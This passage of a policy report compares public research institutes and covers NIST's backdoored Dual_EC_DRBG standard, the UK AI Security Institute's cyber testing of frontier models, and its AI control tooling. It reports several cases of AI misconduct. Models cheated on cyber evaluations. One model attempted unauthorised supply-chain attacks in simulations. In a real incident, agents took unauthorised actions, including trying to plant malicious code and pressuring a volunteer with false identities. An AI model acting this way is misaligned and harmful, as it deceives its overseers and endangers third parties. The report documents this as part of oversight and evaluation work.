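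Accreditation didn't protect the public either. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service, which also assesses the National Physical Laboratory, oversaw the bodies that certified the products. The Inquiry found that the service relied too much on those bodies being candid and had no enforcement powers beyond suspending or withdrawing accreditation. The Inquiry proposed a new construction regulator. According to The Construction Index's *Grenfell report exposes BRE post privatisation failings*, BRE might once have been equipped for that job.

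Commercial AI evaluators depend on the companies they test, much as BRE did. As with the hidden boards, a company could submit a model with extra safeguards and later sell it without them, so an evaluator's report has to state exactly which version and safeguards it examined. Barring testers from advising companies is harder in AI, because a tester who finds a dangerous fault should help the company fix it. An institute could have one team give the advice and another judge the result.

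AI companies have less reason to cheat than Celotex had. A good BS 8414 result opened a valuable market for Celotex's insulation in tall buildings, whereas AI companies don't normally need to pass an AI safety institute's test to sell their products. If governments made passing such tests a condition of sale, companies would be more tempted to cheat, and institutes would need much better defences against cheating.

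### Encryption at NIST

The US standards institute, NIST, has set the federal government's encryption standards for nearly 50 years, as it recounts in *Strengthening Cryptographic Standards and Validation*. Companies have little reason to trust a cipher invented by a rival, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which has more expertise than almost anyone, also spies on other people's communications. This left room for a civilian institute that neither competed with companies nor spied.

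In 1997 NIST began one of its most successful projects, a competition to design a new standard cipher, open to cryptographers from any country. The designers published their entries in full, and they and other cryptographers spent the next few years looking for weaknesses. In 2000 NIST chose a design by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). NIST's staff didn't have to be the world's best cryptographers, because their job was to set clear requirements, run a fair contest and give reasons for their choice.

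NIST later used a similar process for post-quantum cryptography, encryption that should withstand attack by future quantum computers. It began in 2016 and released three standards in August 2024, according to *Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a page from NIST's cybersecurity centre, NCCoE.

The institute's worst failure began in 2006, when it adopted Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating the unpredictable numbers that encryption needs. The method uses two fixed points, P and Q, on a mathematical curve. Starting from a secret number r, it calculates rQ, releases most of the result as its output, and uses rP to make its next secret. Anyone who knows a number e for which P = eQ can recover rQ by guessing the small missing part of the output, multiply it by e to get e(rQ) = rP, and from then on predict every number the generator produces. Working out e from P and Q is practically impossible,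 but whoever chose the two points could have picked e first and kept it.

Cryptographers had worried about the method from the beginning, according to GCN (2013), a trade publication for government technology staff. NIST added an optional workaround to the standard in 2007 but kept the method. In 2013, after press reports that the NSA had tampered with the standard's development, NIST strongly advised people to stop using the method. NIST also said in its *Cryptographic Standards Statement* that it "would not deliberately weaken a cryptographic standard".

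NIST may well have had good intentions, but they wouldn't have protected it from a partner that knew more than it did. As far back as 1993, government auditors reported that NIST followed the NSA's lead on certain standards, according to Truthout's *Government Standards Agency Strongly Suggests Dropping Its Own Encryption Standard*. The law also requires NIST to consult the NSA. An outside committee that reviewed the affair for NIST therefore recommended that the agency hire more of its own cryptographers and adopt more explicit rules on openness.

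AI has now raised doubts about the newer standards. On 16 November 2026 Anthropic gave several independent cryptographers a set of results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind several of NIST's post-quantum standards. The results included a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, found that the computation the attack needs grows much more slowly with problem size than experts had expected. It also found that, at the sizes in use today, the attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far beyond practical reach. The panel expected the attack to improve and urged NIST to standardise alternatives based on different mathematics.

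On 3 December, NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards, and it told organisations to move to them faster. NIST was judging its own product, so the panel's separate analysis makes its confidence easier to accept. But the panel had no authority over the standards, and a company or bank choosing its encryption needs to know whether the official standard still applies. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which seven other large technology companies also signed, backs NIST's standards.

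Companies turned to the government over a second set of discoveries. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the older encryption that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to publish and when. They don't affect the post-quantum standards, and both companies now plan to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

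Confidence in encryption comes largely from years of failed attacks, since nobody has proved that the underlying mathematical problems are hard. These attacks resemble red-teaming, but cryptographers can see the complete design and agree on what counts as breaking it. AI companies often keep their models' inner workings secret and replace the models within months, and researchers still disagree about what a safe model would be. An open competition would suit AI safeguards and test methods better than the models themselves, because a company can publish a monitoring tool and let outsiders attack it without releasing its model.

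## What makes a mission-driven laboratory succeed or fail?

A mission-driven laboratory has a set public goal, and its sponsors judge it by whether it meets that goal, not by its publications or profits. The older safety laboratories sometimes did good technical work that nobody acted on for years, so skill alone isn't enough. Science policy researchers have looked for what else a laboratory needs to succeed, though mostly in laboratories whose goal was to help industry.

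Research on what makes these laboratories succeed or fail is scarcer than their public funding would suggest. *Benchmarking Research and Technology Organizations (RTOs)* (2023), written about Brazil's industrial institutes, calls academic work on such bodies "surprisingly scarce". Guinet, in *The Changing Role of Government Research Institutes in Innovation Systems*, adds that cross-country comparisons using a single method are even rarer. Many studies count patents, as the European Patent Office did in *The role of European public research in patenting and innovation* (2025). Patents are easy to count, but they don't show that anybody uses the inventions.

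### A committed user

In the 1990s Korea's ETRI helped develop a mobile telephone system based on CDMA, which lets many calls share the same radio frequencies by giving each call its own code. Manufacturers worked on the equipment and a Korean operator was committed to running the network, so ETRI's engineers knew who would build the system, who would run it and what it had to do.

Japan's Fifth Generation Computer project, which the trade ministry launched in the 1980s, had no such users waiting. Its researchers wanted to build computers that reasoned by logical inference and used many processors at once. They met many of their technical aims, but few organisations had work that needed such a machine, and ordinary computers kept getting faster and cheaper. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the Japanese researchers were trying to invent a new kind of computing, while ETRI was turning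 an existing technique into a working network.

The case of Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) resembles ETRI's. *Role of Public Research Institutes in National Innovation Systems in Industrialized Countries* (Intarakumnerd and Goto, 2016) compares it with four other well-known institutes, using interviews from 2013 to 2016 and the institutes' own reports. ITRI drafted a common design for a notebook computer and asked a trade association to help coordinate the work. Forty-six companies joined. ITRI developed a prototype, turned it into standard components that the companies could mass-produce, and trained their staff. Many of its engineers then moved to the companies and took their knowledge with them.

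A laboratory doesn't always need a user for its work at the start. A researcher at a Japanese government laboratory in Osaka, now part of the national institute AIST, worked out how to make a type of carbon fibre before any company could produce it commercially. The textile and chemical firm Toray licensed the patent, developed a commercial process with the laboratory's help, and went on to control about 40 per cent of the world market.

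Customers of Fraunhofer, Germany's largest public organisation for applied research, show their commitment by paying for contracts. *Do Companies Benefit from Public Research Organizations?* (Comin, Licht and colleagues, 2019) estimated what firms gained from these contracts by linking Fraunhofer's confidential project records to a survey that follows the performance of German firms. The gains added up to 18 per cent in sales and 12 per cent in productivity over 15 years. Firms gained more if they returned for further projects, and more from creating new technology than from adopting existing technology. An earlier version of the study linked the gains to sales of new products and a larger share of graduates on firms' staff.

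These numbers are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. A firm that is about to grow may also be more likely to commission research, and following firms over time only partly solves that problem. One of the four authors also worked at a Fraunhofer institute. Their boldest estimate is that doubling Fraunhofer's income from industry, an increase of €0.68 billion, would raise productivity across the German economy by 0.55 per cent. With annual output above €3 trillion, that would add over €16 billion, or about 24 times the extra spending. Fraunhofer itself warns readers not to treat its impact results as precise estimates.

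Governments sometimes try to create users for a laboratory's research by setting targets for outside income. In 1985 the Australian government told its national research organisation, CSIRO, to earn 30 per cent of its income from outside. Intarakumnerd and Goto credit the target with getting CSIRO's researchers to talk to companies. But most of the outside money came from other government bodies, and industry still supplied less than 20 per cent of CSIRO's revenue in 2014–15.

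An institute can also fail because its paying users are the wrong ones. Intarakumnerd and Goto conclude that an institute meant to help industry serves it well enough if industry provides much of its income. The British fire laboratory that helped insulation makers get through their tests before the Grenfell fire would have met that standard. A safety institute's main user has to be someone who wants to know about danger, such as a regulator or a minister, and who says in advance what will happen if a result is bad.

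### Who pays, and for how long

The five institutes differ widely in how much core funding they get and in how long their researchers stay.

| Institute | Main work | Core government funding | How long researchers stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraunhofer (Germany) | Contract research for firms | About a third | 60 per cent have contracts of three to five years |
| ITRI (Taiwan) | Upgrading industries and starting new ones | None; 65 per cent from government projects it competes for, 35 per cent from industry | Fewer than half of staff stay until they retire |
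| CSIRO (Australia) | Turning research into products and services | 60 per cent | About 4 per cent of staff leave each year |
| AIST (Japan) | Bringing discoveries into industrial use | 75 per cent | 86 per cent have tenure |
| NIST (United States) | Measurement and standards | About 85 per cent | Many stay long-term, without tenure |

Intarakumnerd and Goto conclude that an institute that helps today's industry should get about a third of its money from core grants, a third from competitive grants and a third from companies. They conclude that one that does long-term research or produces public goods, such as standards, needs direct government grants and fairly permanent staff. Some of NIST's measurement services, for example, don't cover their own costs. AI safety testing is closer to NIST's work than to Fraunhofer's, because much of it is also a public good.

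ITRI shows that an institute can do well without any core grant. About half of its revenue comes from long-term or exploratory projects, so competing for money hasn't confined it to short-term work. However, the researchers compared only five large, famous institutes, all with successes, so they couldn't tell whether unsuccessful institutes had similar funding. But they do cite an older study by Rush and colleagues of eight institutes in eight countries, which also listed consistent funding and demanding users among the factors behind success.

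The best example of what core funding can buy is the Vaccine Research Center, part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which Traficonte (2025) describes in *Government Research*. When the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus arrived in January 2020, the center's scientists already had money, a mixed team and experience with related viruses. They quickly identified the part of the virus that a vaccine should target and worked with Moderna on the vaccine. Francis Collins, a former NIH director, told Traficonte that such a group would be hard to fund through grants. Collins has an interest in defending his old organisation, but a team that had to apply for a new grant first would have lost time.

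Traficonte argues that government research has an advantage in risky projects that need great scale, many disciplines and long-term funding. Few projects need all of these, and a short study of one AI model's behaviour probably needs none of them. Korea's move towards core funding may eventually provide better evidence, because the same institutes will have worked under both funding systems.

### A mission narrow enough to judge

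After the Cold War, the US Department of Energy's laboratories had less weapons work and looked for other work. In 1994 the department asked Robert Galvin, a former head of Motorola, to lead a task force on the future of ten of the laboratories. Its 23 members were mostly executives and academics, and included Henry Kendall, the physicist who had called the Idaho reactor test meaningless. Their report was the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's *Alternative Futures for the Department of Energy National Laboratories* (1995), usually known as the Galvin report.

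The task force found it "ironic" that the laboratories were searching so hard for new missions when important work remained in national security, energy, the environment and basic science. It said the hope that they could supply useful technology to a broad range of industries was a myth. Congress's auditors came to a similar view a month later. GAO's *Department of Energy* (1995) told Congress that the laboratories lacked clearly defined missions and worked together poorly on national problems.

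*Reinventing public R&D* (Jaffe and Lerner, 2001) tested part of this complaint. Starting in 1980, Congress passed a series of laws telling federal laboratories to transfer technology to industry and making it easier for them to license patents and do joint research with firms. The paper covered 23 research centers that the Department of Energy owned and contractors ran. Their successful patent applications rose from about 200 in 1981 to more than 450 in 1993, even though inflation-adjusted research spending fell. Patenting was about 50 per cent higher from 1987 onwards, after allowing for differences between laboratories.

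More patents could have meant worse ones. To check, Jaffe and Lerner counted how often later patents cited each laboratory patent and compared the counts with those for other patents in the same field and year. American universities had also increased their patenting in the 1980s, and their citation rates had dropped sharply, but the laboratories' rates held steady or rose slightly. This result made the laboratories look better than the Galvin report had suggested.

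However, Jaffe and Lerner mostly agreed with Galvin about focus. They measured it by squaring each technology class's share of a laboratory's patents and adding up the results, so a laboratory with all its patents in one class scores 1. The average score fell from 0.27 to 0.15 during the period, equivalent to going from about four equal fields to about seven. More focused laboratories had more patents, and those that lost the most focus had fewer patents and fewer citations per patent.

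This is the best statistical evidence for a narrow mission, but it isn't conclusive. The links between focus and patents became too uncertain to rely on once Jaffe and Lerner allowed for lasting differences between the laboratories. More focused laboratories also seemed to sign fewer joint research agreements with companies. And having fewer patents may be a cause of lost focus rather than a result, since a laboratory whose main field is yielding less has good reason to try others.

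Livermore, a weapons laboratory in California, shows how an institute can drift from its mission. In 1994 it received $55 million from the Department of Energy for joint projects with companies. It took on almost 200 of these projects around that time, mostly small and spread across many fields, and its officials came to feel that they distracted staff from their main work. After Congress cut the money in 1995, Livermore dropped most of the projects that had little to do with its mission. One project it kept was a joint effort with two other laboratories to make computer chips with extreme ultraviolet light. Intel, Motorola and Advanced Micro Devices were contributing $250 million to it over three years.

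Which missions are sensible also depends on the laboratory, as Michael Crow and Barry Bozeman argue in *Limited by Design* (1998), which Rick Borchelt reviewed in Issues in Science and Technology's *Making Sense of the National Labs*. They counted between 16,000 and 17,000 American research laboratories with at least 25 staff, only about 700 of them federal. They sorted laboratories into nine types by how strongly government influenced their research and how far their output was meant for the market or the public, and argued that each type needs its own policy. For instance, they thought basic research laboratories should stay out of commercial work, while some applied ones should get flexible money to develop their technology further.

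Borchelt was only partly convinced by the classification. More than 90 per cent of the government laboratories fell into two of the nine types, which suggests that one policy might suit most of them. He also complained that a quarter of the book was promotional text written by the laboratories. The classification is still a useful warning against, for example, copying Fraunhofer's funding rules for an institute that has no commercial customers.

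A mission can also be too narrow. The Vaccine Research Center's original task in the 1990s was to find an HIV vaccine. By 2020 it hadn't found one, and a strict reviewer might have closed it before its greatest success. But the center had stayed focused on vaccines, and its skills carried over from one virus to the next. An AI safety institute could similarly commit to a lasting problem, such as measuring whether models help people make weapons, and change its tests as the models change.

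### Freedom from managers, and checks on that freedom

The Galvin report's harshest criticism was of the government. Contractors were supposed to run the laboratories with some independence, but Department of Energy officials had kept adding rules, audits and approvals. The report lists about forty anecdotes of this. It also describes how the department treated each laboratory as hundreds of projects, each with its own program manager in the department. Staff spent so much effort on compliance that their research suffered.

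Galvin's task force wanted to turn most of the laboratories into one or more non-profit corporations. The government would become a customer that bought results without telling the laboratories how to produce them. Funding would cover several years at a time, and trustees from science and industry would choose the managers. When the task force asked how much this might save, laboratory staff, who would have gained freedom from the change, guessed between 10 and 50 per cent.

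The American Institute of Physics's *Congressional Reaction to Galvin Task Force Report* (1995) reports that Congress approved of many of the findings but not of the proposed corporations. The Department of Energy wasn't persuaded either and promised to improve its management instead. Borchelt counted some 20 expert panels and commissions on the federal laboratories since 1978, none with much effect on how the system worked. Issues in Science and Technology's *Fixing the National Laboratory System* describes the result as "a mountain of incompatible recommendations".

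Another commission, which the government created in 2014, also concluded that excessive oversight was the laboratories' main problem. The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight disagreed in *Energy Lab Commission Appeals for More Trust, Less Oversight*. It accepted that red tape might hurt productivity but doubted that the commission's proposals would improve the most troubled laboratories.

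Both sides have a point, because "oversight" covers very different things. An outside scientist who asks whether a test measured the right thing may add a lot to safety, while an official who must approve each purchase adds little. The Galvin report didn't always separate these kinds of oversight. For example, it criticized the department for giving too much influence to advisory bodies such as the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which made recommendations without appearing to weigh costs and benefits. That criticism may have been fair about the costs, but the panel that had examined nuclear weapon safety five years earlier found too little independent review.

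CSIRO provides a better model. Every four or five years, academics and people from industry with no conflict of interest review each of its business units. Their reviews contributed to the closure of a few major research programmes and changed the direction of others. NIST also uses outside scientists to review its work. Intarakumnerd and Goto recommend that governments set only a broad direction and then judge the results. However, they base this on the practice of five institutes and didn't measure the effects of government interference.

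Jaffe and Lerner tested one form of accountability, the risk that a contractor will lose its job. Laboratories that had changed contractors signed more research agreements with companies, but a given laboratory didn't sign noticeably more around the time it changed contractors. The data included too few changes to show whether competition for the contract improves the work.

### Five conditions to check

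Together, the studies and cases point to five conditions, each of which a government could check in an AI safety institute.

| Condition | Test | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A defined user | Has a named body agreed what it will do if the result is bad? | Moderate: a large study of firms and several cases, but mostly with paying customers |
| Stable core funding | Could the institute keep its staff and tests going for five years if it published unwelcome results? | Moderate for standards and other public goods, weak elsewhere |
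| Technical autonomy | Do the scientists choose the methods and decide what the results mean? | Weak: expert panels, interviews and anecdotes |
| Outside review | Has a review by people with no stake in the work ever stopped or changed a programme? | Weak in these studies, stronger in the record of past safety failures |
| A narrow mission | Could an outsider tell after five years whether the institute had met its goal? | Moderate: data on 23 laboratories, with cause and effect unclear |

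Some of these conditions can conflict. A committed user may want to choose the tests, which reduces the scientists' autonomy. Secure funding makes it easier to ignore a critical review. A government can ease the first problem by letting the user set the question and letting the scientists choose the method. It can ease the second by having reviewers report to someone other than the institute's director.

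### Measuring harm avoided

The main weakness of this evidence is that most of the studies measure patents, sales or growth, while a safety institute's job is to prevent harm. Suppose an institute's work cuts the yearly chance of a serious AI accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. That would be a great achievement, but the chance of getting through ten years without an accident would rise only from 82 to 90 per cent. Most likely there would be no accident either way, so nobody could tell from the record whether the institute had done anything. Even over a century, there would be, on average, only two accidents without the institute and one with it.

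An institute would have to judge its success by measures close to its daily work, such as how many serious faults it found before a model's release, whether the company fixed them, and whether other testers got the same results. Its effect is harder to measure than a vaccine's, because nobody can run a trial on a whole country's AI safety the way researchers compare vaccinated people with unvaccinated ones.

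The findings about money and focus probably apply best to AI safety institutes, because they concern how people organise long, difficult work. The findings about users apply less well. A firm that hires Fraunhofer wants the project to succeed and can see the result in its sales, whereas a successful safety test may find a fault that costs an AI company money. Fraunhofer's estimated returns are almost no use for estimating the value of a safety institute.

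Measures that stand in for a laboratory's mission can also change what it does. In 1994 the Department of Energy gave the contract for its Idaho laboratory, the old reactor testing station, to a group led by Lockheed. The company gave up several million dollars of its annual fee in return for 20 to 35 per cent of the laboratory's licensing income. That income rose from $16,000 in fiscal year 1993 to $386,000 in 1998, and the laboratory produced 27 start-ups between 1995 and 1998, compared with one in the previous three years. The department praised this work, but in September 1998 it decided to put the contract out to bid again because it was worried about Lockheed's worker safety record and its failure to carry out an environmental cleanup at the agreed price.

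## What does the UK gain from a research institute inside a ministry?

Being inside a ministry gives the UK AI Security Institute's scientists a direct route to the people who make policy, and information about threats that outsiders can't easily see. It also lets ministers reorganise the institute or change what it studies, and they have done both. The institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, then broke up that department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government.

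### A new name and a narrower remit

The institute grew out of the taskforce the government set up in April 2023. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected its focus on serious risks, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks and commit fraud or child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. It would no longer focus on biased algorithms or freedom of speech, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift*.

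Some critics saw a turn towards the military. The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, from the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, pointed to the UK institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. AI Now took this as a sign that the government was turning its attention to using frontier models in defence, and warned that the models have security weaknesses of their own.

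The institute's later work only partly bears out that fear, because its research has stayed broader than the new name suggests. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published three months after the renaming, still covered the loss of human control over AI, manipulation of people and wider effects on society. In December 2025 the institute's researchers published a study of AI persuasion in the journal Science, with more than 76,000 participants. They have also studied whether chatbots misinform voters and why models flatter their users. Still, a minister was able to drop bias from the remit with little more than a speech.

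### Staff and security partners

The institute has used its budget of £66 million a year to hire senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It can't match company salaries, but it offers large computing resources and early access to leading models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, judge its recruitment a success. People who have trained frontier models know where to look for faults. But some may want to work for an AI company again, which gives them a reason not to antagonise those companies.

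The institute's closest partners in government are security bodies. They include the defence laboratory, the National Cyber Security Centre (the government's technical authority on cyber security), and the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a partnership set up to study AI's effects on national security.

These partners know about threats that a non-profit can't easily learn about, and they help decide what the institute tests. The institute and its partners identify attacks that could cause serious harm, such as one on a power grid. The institute's researchers work out which skills a model would need to help with such an attack, and build tests of those skills. By May 2025 they had more than 80 automated cyber tests. Because automated tests can miss what a skilled attacker would get out of a model, cyber specialists also question models by hand. To study how humans could lose control of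 AI, the researchers borrowed fault tree analysis from the nuclear and aviation industries. It starts with an accident and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

### Testing Claude Mythos Preview

The institute's cyber evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview is an example of how a test works, from getting access to reporting the results. Anthropic, which announced the model on 7 April 2026, let the institute test it before deployment.

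The testers began with "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden data. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded at these 73 per cent of the time, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

Each exercise tests one skill, whereas a real attack links many steps across several machines. The institute therefore built a cyber range, a simulated network on which a model can practise a whole attack. This range, "The Last Ones", represents a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

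The testers ran Mythos Preview on the range ten times, with a limit of 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per run. The model took over the whole network in three runs, which no model had done before, and completed an average of 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers on the way, so the test was little evidence of its skill with industrial systems.

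The institute published these results with a warning about their limits. Neither range had defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once given access, but did not conclude that it could break into well-defended ones. It also advised organisations to install security updates, control access and keep proper logs, and pointed them to an NCSC scheme that helps with this.

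Three successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate from about 7 to 65 per cent. The average number of steps is more informative because it also uses the unsuccessful runs. The human comparison is weaker still because the 20 hours is an estimate.

The result also went out of date within weeks. Anthropic gave the institute a newer version of the same model, which completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. Chance could easily explain the improvement from three to six on "The Last Ones", but no model had completed "Cooling Tower" before. A company can therefore change a model substantially without changing its name.

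### The Frontier AI Trends Report and what came after

In December 2025 the institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on two years of tests. By then it had tested more than 30 models, according to *Our 2025 year in review* by Beaumont (2025), then the institute's director. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) explains that the government wanted the report to inform policy and give ministers, companies and researchers the same evidence.

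The tests showed rapid progress in biology, chemistry, software engineering and cyber security. In biology, experts with a doctorate or equivalent experience scored 38 per cent on the AI Security Institute's questions, and the best models scored far higher. In chemistry, where the experts scored 48 per cent, models were catching up fast. The institute cautioned that answering questions is much easier than helping someone in a laboratory, so it also tests whether models can write experimental procedures and work out why an experiment failed. Companies' safeguards were improving, but the institute's testers kept finding ways around them.

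The cyber findings have changed most since then. The institute estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that time horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. At that rate, the tasks get almost six times longer each year, rather than almost three times. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend predicted.

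The direction of the trend is clearer than its exact speed. The institute timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take a human eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a low token limit, so these tasks can no longer measure the limit of its abilities. But the 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one earlier model is left out, and METR's separate tests of software tasks imply a similar rate of 4.2 months.

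In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that the best open-weight model trailed the leading closed models in cyber skills by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. This matters for security because anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer can't withdraw it or enforce safeguards once people have copies. If the gap persists, a government that sees a dangerous new skill in a closed model may have only about half a year before an open-weight model has it too.

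Later tests have focused more on how models behave. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a July finding that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. Cheating can make a score misleading because the model may have reached the answer without the skill being tested. In September the institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised software supply chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had.

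### An accident in the institute's own tests

By then a similar attack had happened outside a simulation. On 28 July 2026 the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a system that was running a cyber test. The testers had given AI agents open internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters to see the most the models could do. In ten of the test's 122 runs, which used seven models, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*.

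Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the volunteer in charge, who refused the code. Staff stopped the test within about an hour of discovering the problem, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

The institute accepted part of the blame. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and hadn't reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. Nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to complete by permitted means. The institute has since tightened its controls on internet access, begun adding live monitoring and said it would ask METR for an independent review.

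The accident weakens the argument that dangerous tests are safer when a government runs them. Any institute that removes a model's safeguards needs strong containment, whoever owns it. The institute did publish its own errors and the number of runs affected, which makes it more open than the British fire laboratory that left awkward facts out of its reports.

### Access and influence

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute has been highly effective, but they warn that its access to unreleased models has come under threat because it depends on the companies' goodwill rather than on law. In October 2026 the government announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, following work with developers and the US government (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). The American involvement suggests that Britain may now need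 the US government's cooperation as well as the companies'.

In return, companies learn about faults in their models. The institute's biological red-teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of weaknesses, including new universal jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past a model's safeguards on almost any subject. A company would rather learn about these privately from a tester than after an attack. But this arrangement works best for faults the company wants to fix, and it gives the institute little leverage over a company that disputes a finding or wants to release the model anyway.

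The institute has more influence inside government. It runs crisis exercises for officials and national security staff, and it is working with the NCSC on how the country should respond to incidents involving AI agents. On 30 November 2026 it published its directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times (*Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

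That same day Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than humans can control it, and called for a G20 agreement in 2027. The timing looks planned, so it doesn't prove that the scientists changed his mind. But few outside evaluators could get a technical warning and a prime minister's response into the news on the same day.

Burnham's new AI Taskforce, based in the prime minister's office, is meant to use AI for economic growth and better public services. In September 2026 Jade Leung became both the institute's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Her two jobs could bring safety evidence into decisions about growth early, but they could also make it awkward for the institute to publish a result that threatens a deal with an AI company.

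### Inspect

The institute's free testing software, Inspect, is useful to people who will never see the institute's confidential results. The institute released Inspect as open source in spring 2024, so anyone can use, check or change the code. An evaluator supplies a set of tasks, decides which tools the model may use and chooses how to score the answers, sometimes using a second model to grade them. Inspect runs the tests and records what the model did.

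Before such tools existed, each research group had to write much of this code itself, and small differences between programs could change a model's score. Shared software removes some of those differences. It doesn't improve a badly designed test, and a fault in it could affect many laboratories at once, though outsiders can inspect the code.

The institute has added dozens of ready-made tests, tools for containing AI agents, and ControlArena, a library for experiments on keeping untrustworthy models under control. Beaumont says governments, companies and academics use this software, and calls it the most widely used of any government-backed evaluation tools. There are few other such tools, but Inspect is still a good example of a public good, free even to AI companies that could have afforded to write their own.

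### The Alignment Project

The institute also funds outside research through the Alignment Project, which supports work on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under human control. The project launched in July 2025 with just over £15 million. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that by February 2026 it had £27 million and 60 projects. The average grant was therefore about £450,000. Researchers at 466 institutions in 42 countries submitted more than 800 applications. The winners include economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could keep an AI system in check, and physicists at Stanford who want to make the results of training more predictable.

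Some of the money comes from the companies whose models the institute tests. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also contribute, as do charities and public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia. The fund might favour research that companies find useful over research that could embarrass them, and this is a bigger danger than a company buying a good test result.

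The selection rules offer some protection. Staff checked that applicants were eligible, then judged each short proposal on its relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and team. They invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and helped them with their plans. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. However, according to fundsforNGOs, a website that lists grants, each funder also scored the final applications by its own criteria, so companies that joined early, such as Anthropic, may have had some say in which projects won.

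OpenAI and Microsoft probably had less influence on the funding decisions. *The Alignment Project*, the AI Security Institute's official call for applications, scheduled those decisions for November 2025, and the government did not announce the two companies' support until February 2026. But the decisions may have run late, or the companies may have been involved before the announcement.

Some of the fund's seven advisers also have ties to AI companies or to a grant recipient. One is a Google DeepMind scientist, and another is Zico Kolter, a professor who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. A third is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose non-profit, LawZero, won one of the grants. Few people understand alignment well, so some overlap is hard to avoid, and LawZero may well have deserved its grant. The fund could address most of these worries by publishing each funder's scores and naming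 anyone who stood aside from a decision.

The project's uncertain future is a more immediate problem. In February 2026 the government promised that a second round would open that summer. The AI Security Institute now tells applicants that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. Alignment research takes years, and a researcher who has just hired a team can't rely on a fund that may not return.

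### The National Physical Laboratory and the Alan Turing Institute

Britain has two older public institutes with relevant skills. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) has so far worked more on methods and standards for AI than on testing frontier models. Besides the 2025 meeting on measuring trustworthiness, it is a partner in the AI Standards Hub, which started in 2022 and helps companies, regulators and campaigners take part in writing AI standards.

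The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, leads the hub, and the British Standards Institution is the third partner. Universities founded the Turing Institute as a charity in 2015, and much of its money comes from government. In 2025 Kyle pressed it to focus on defence and national security, which brought its remit closer to that of the AI Security Institute.

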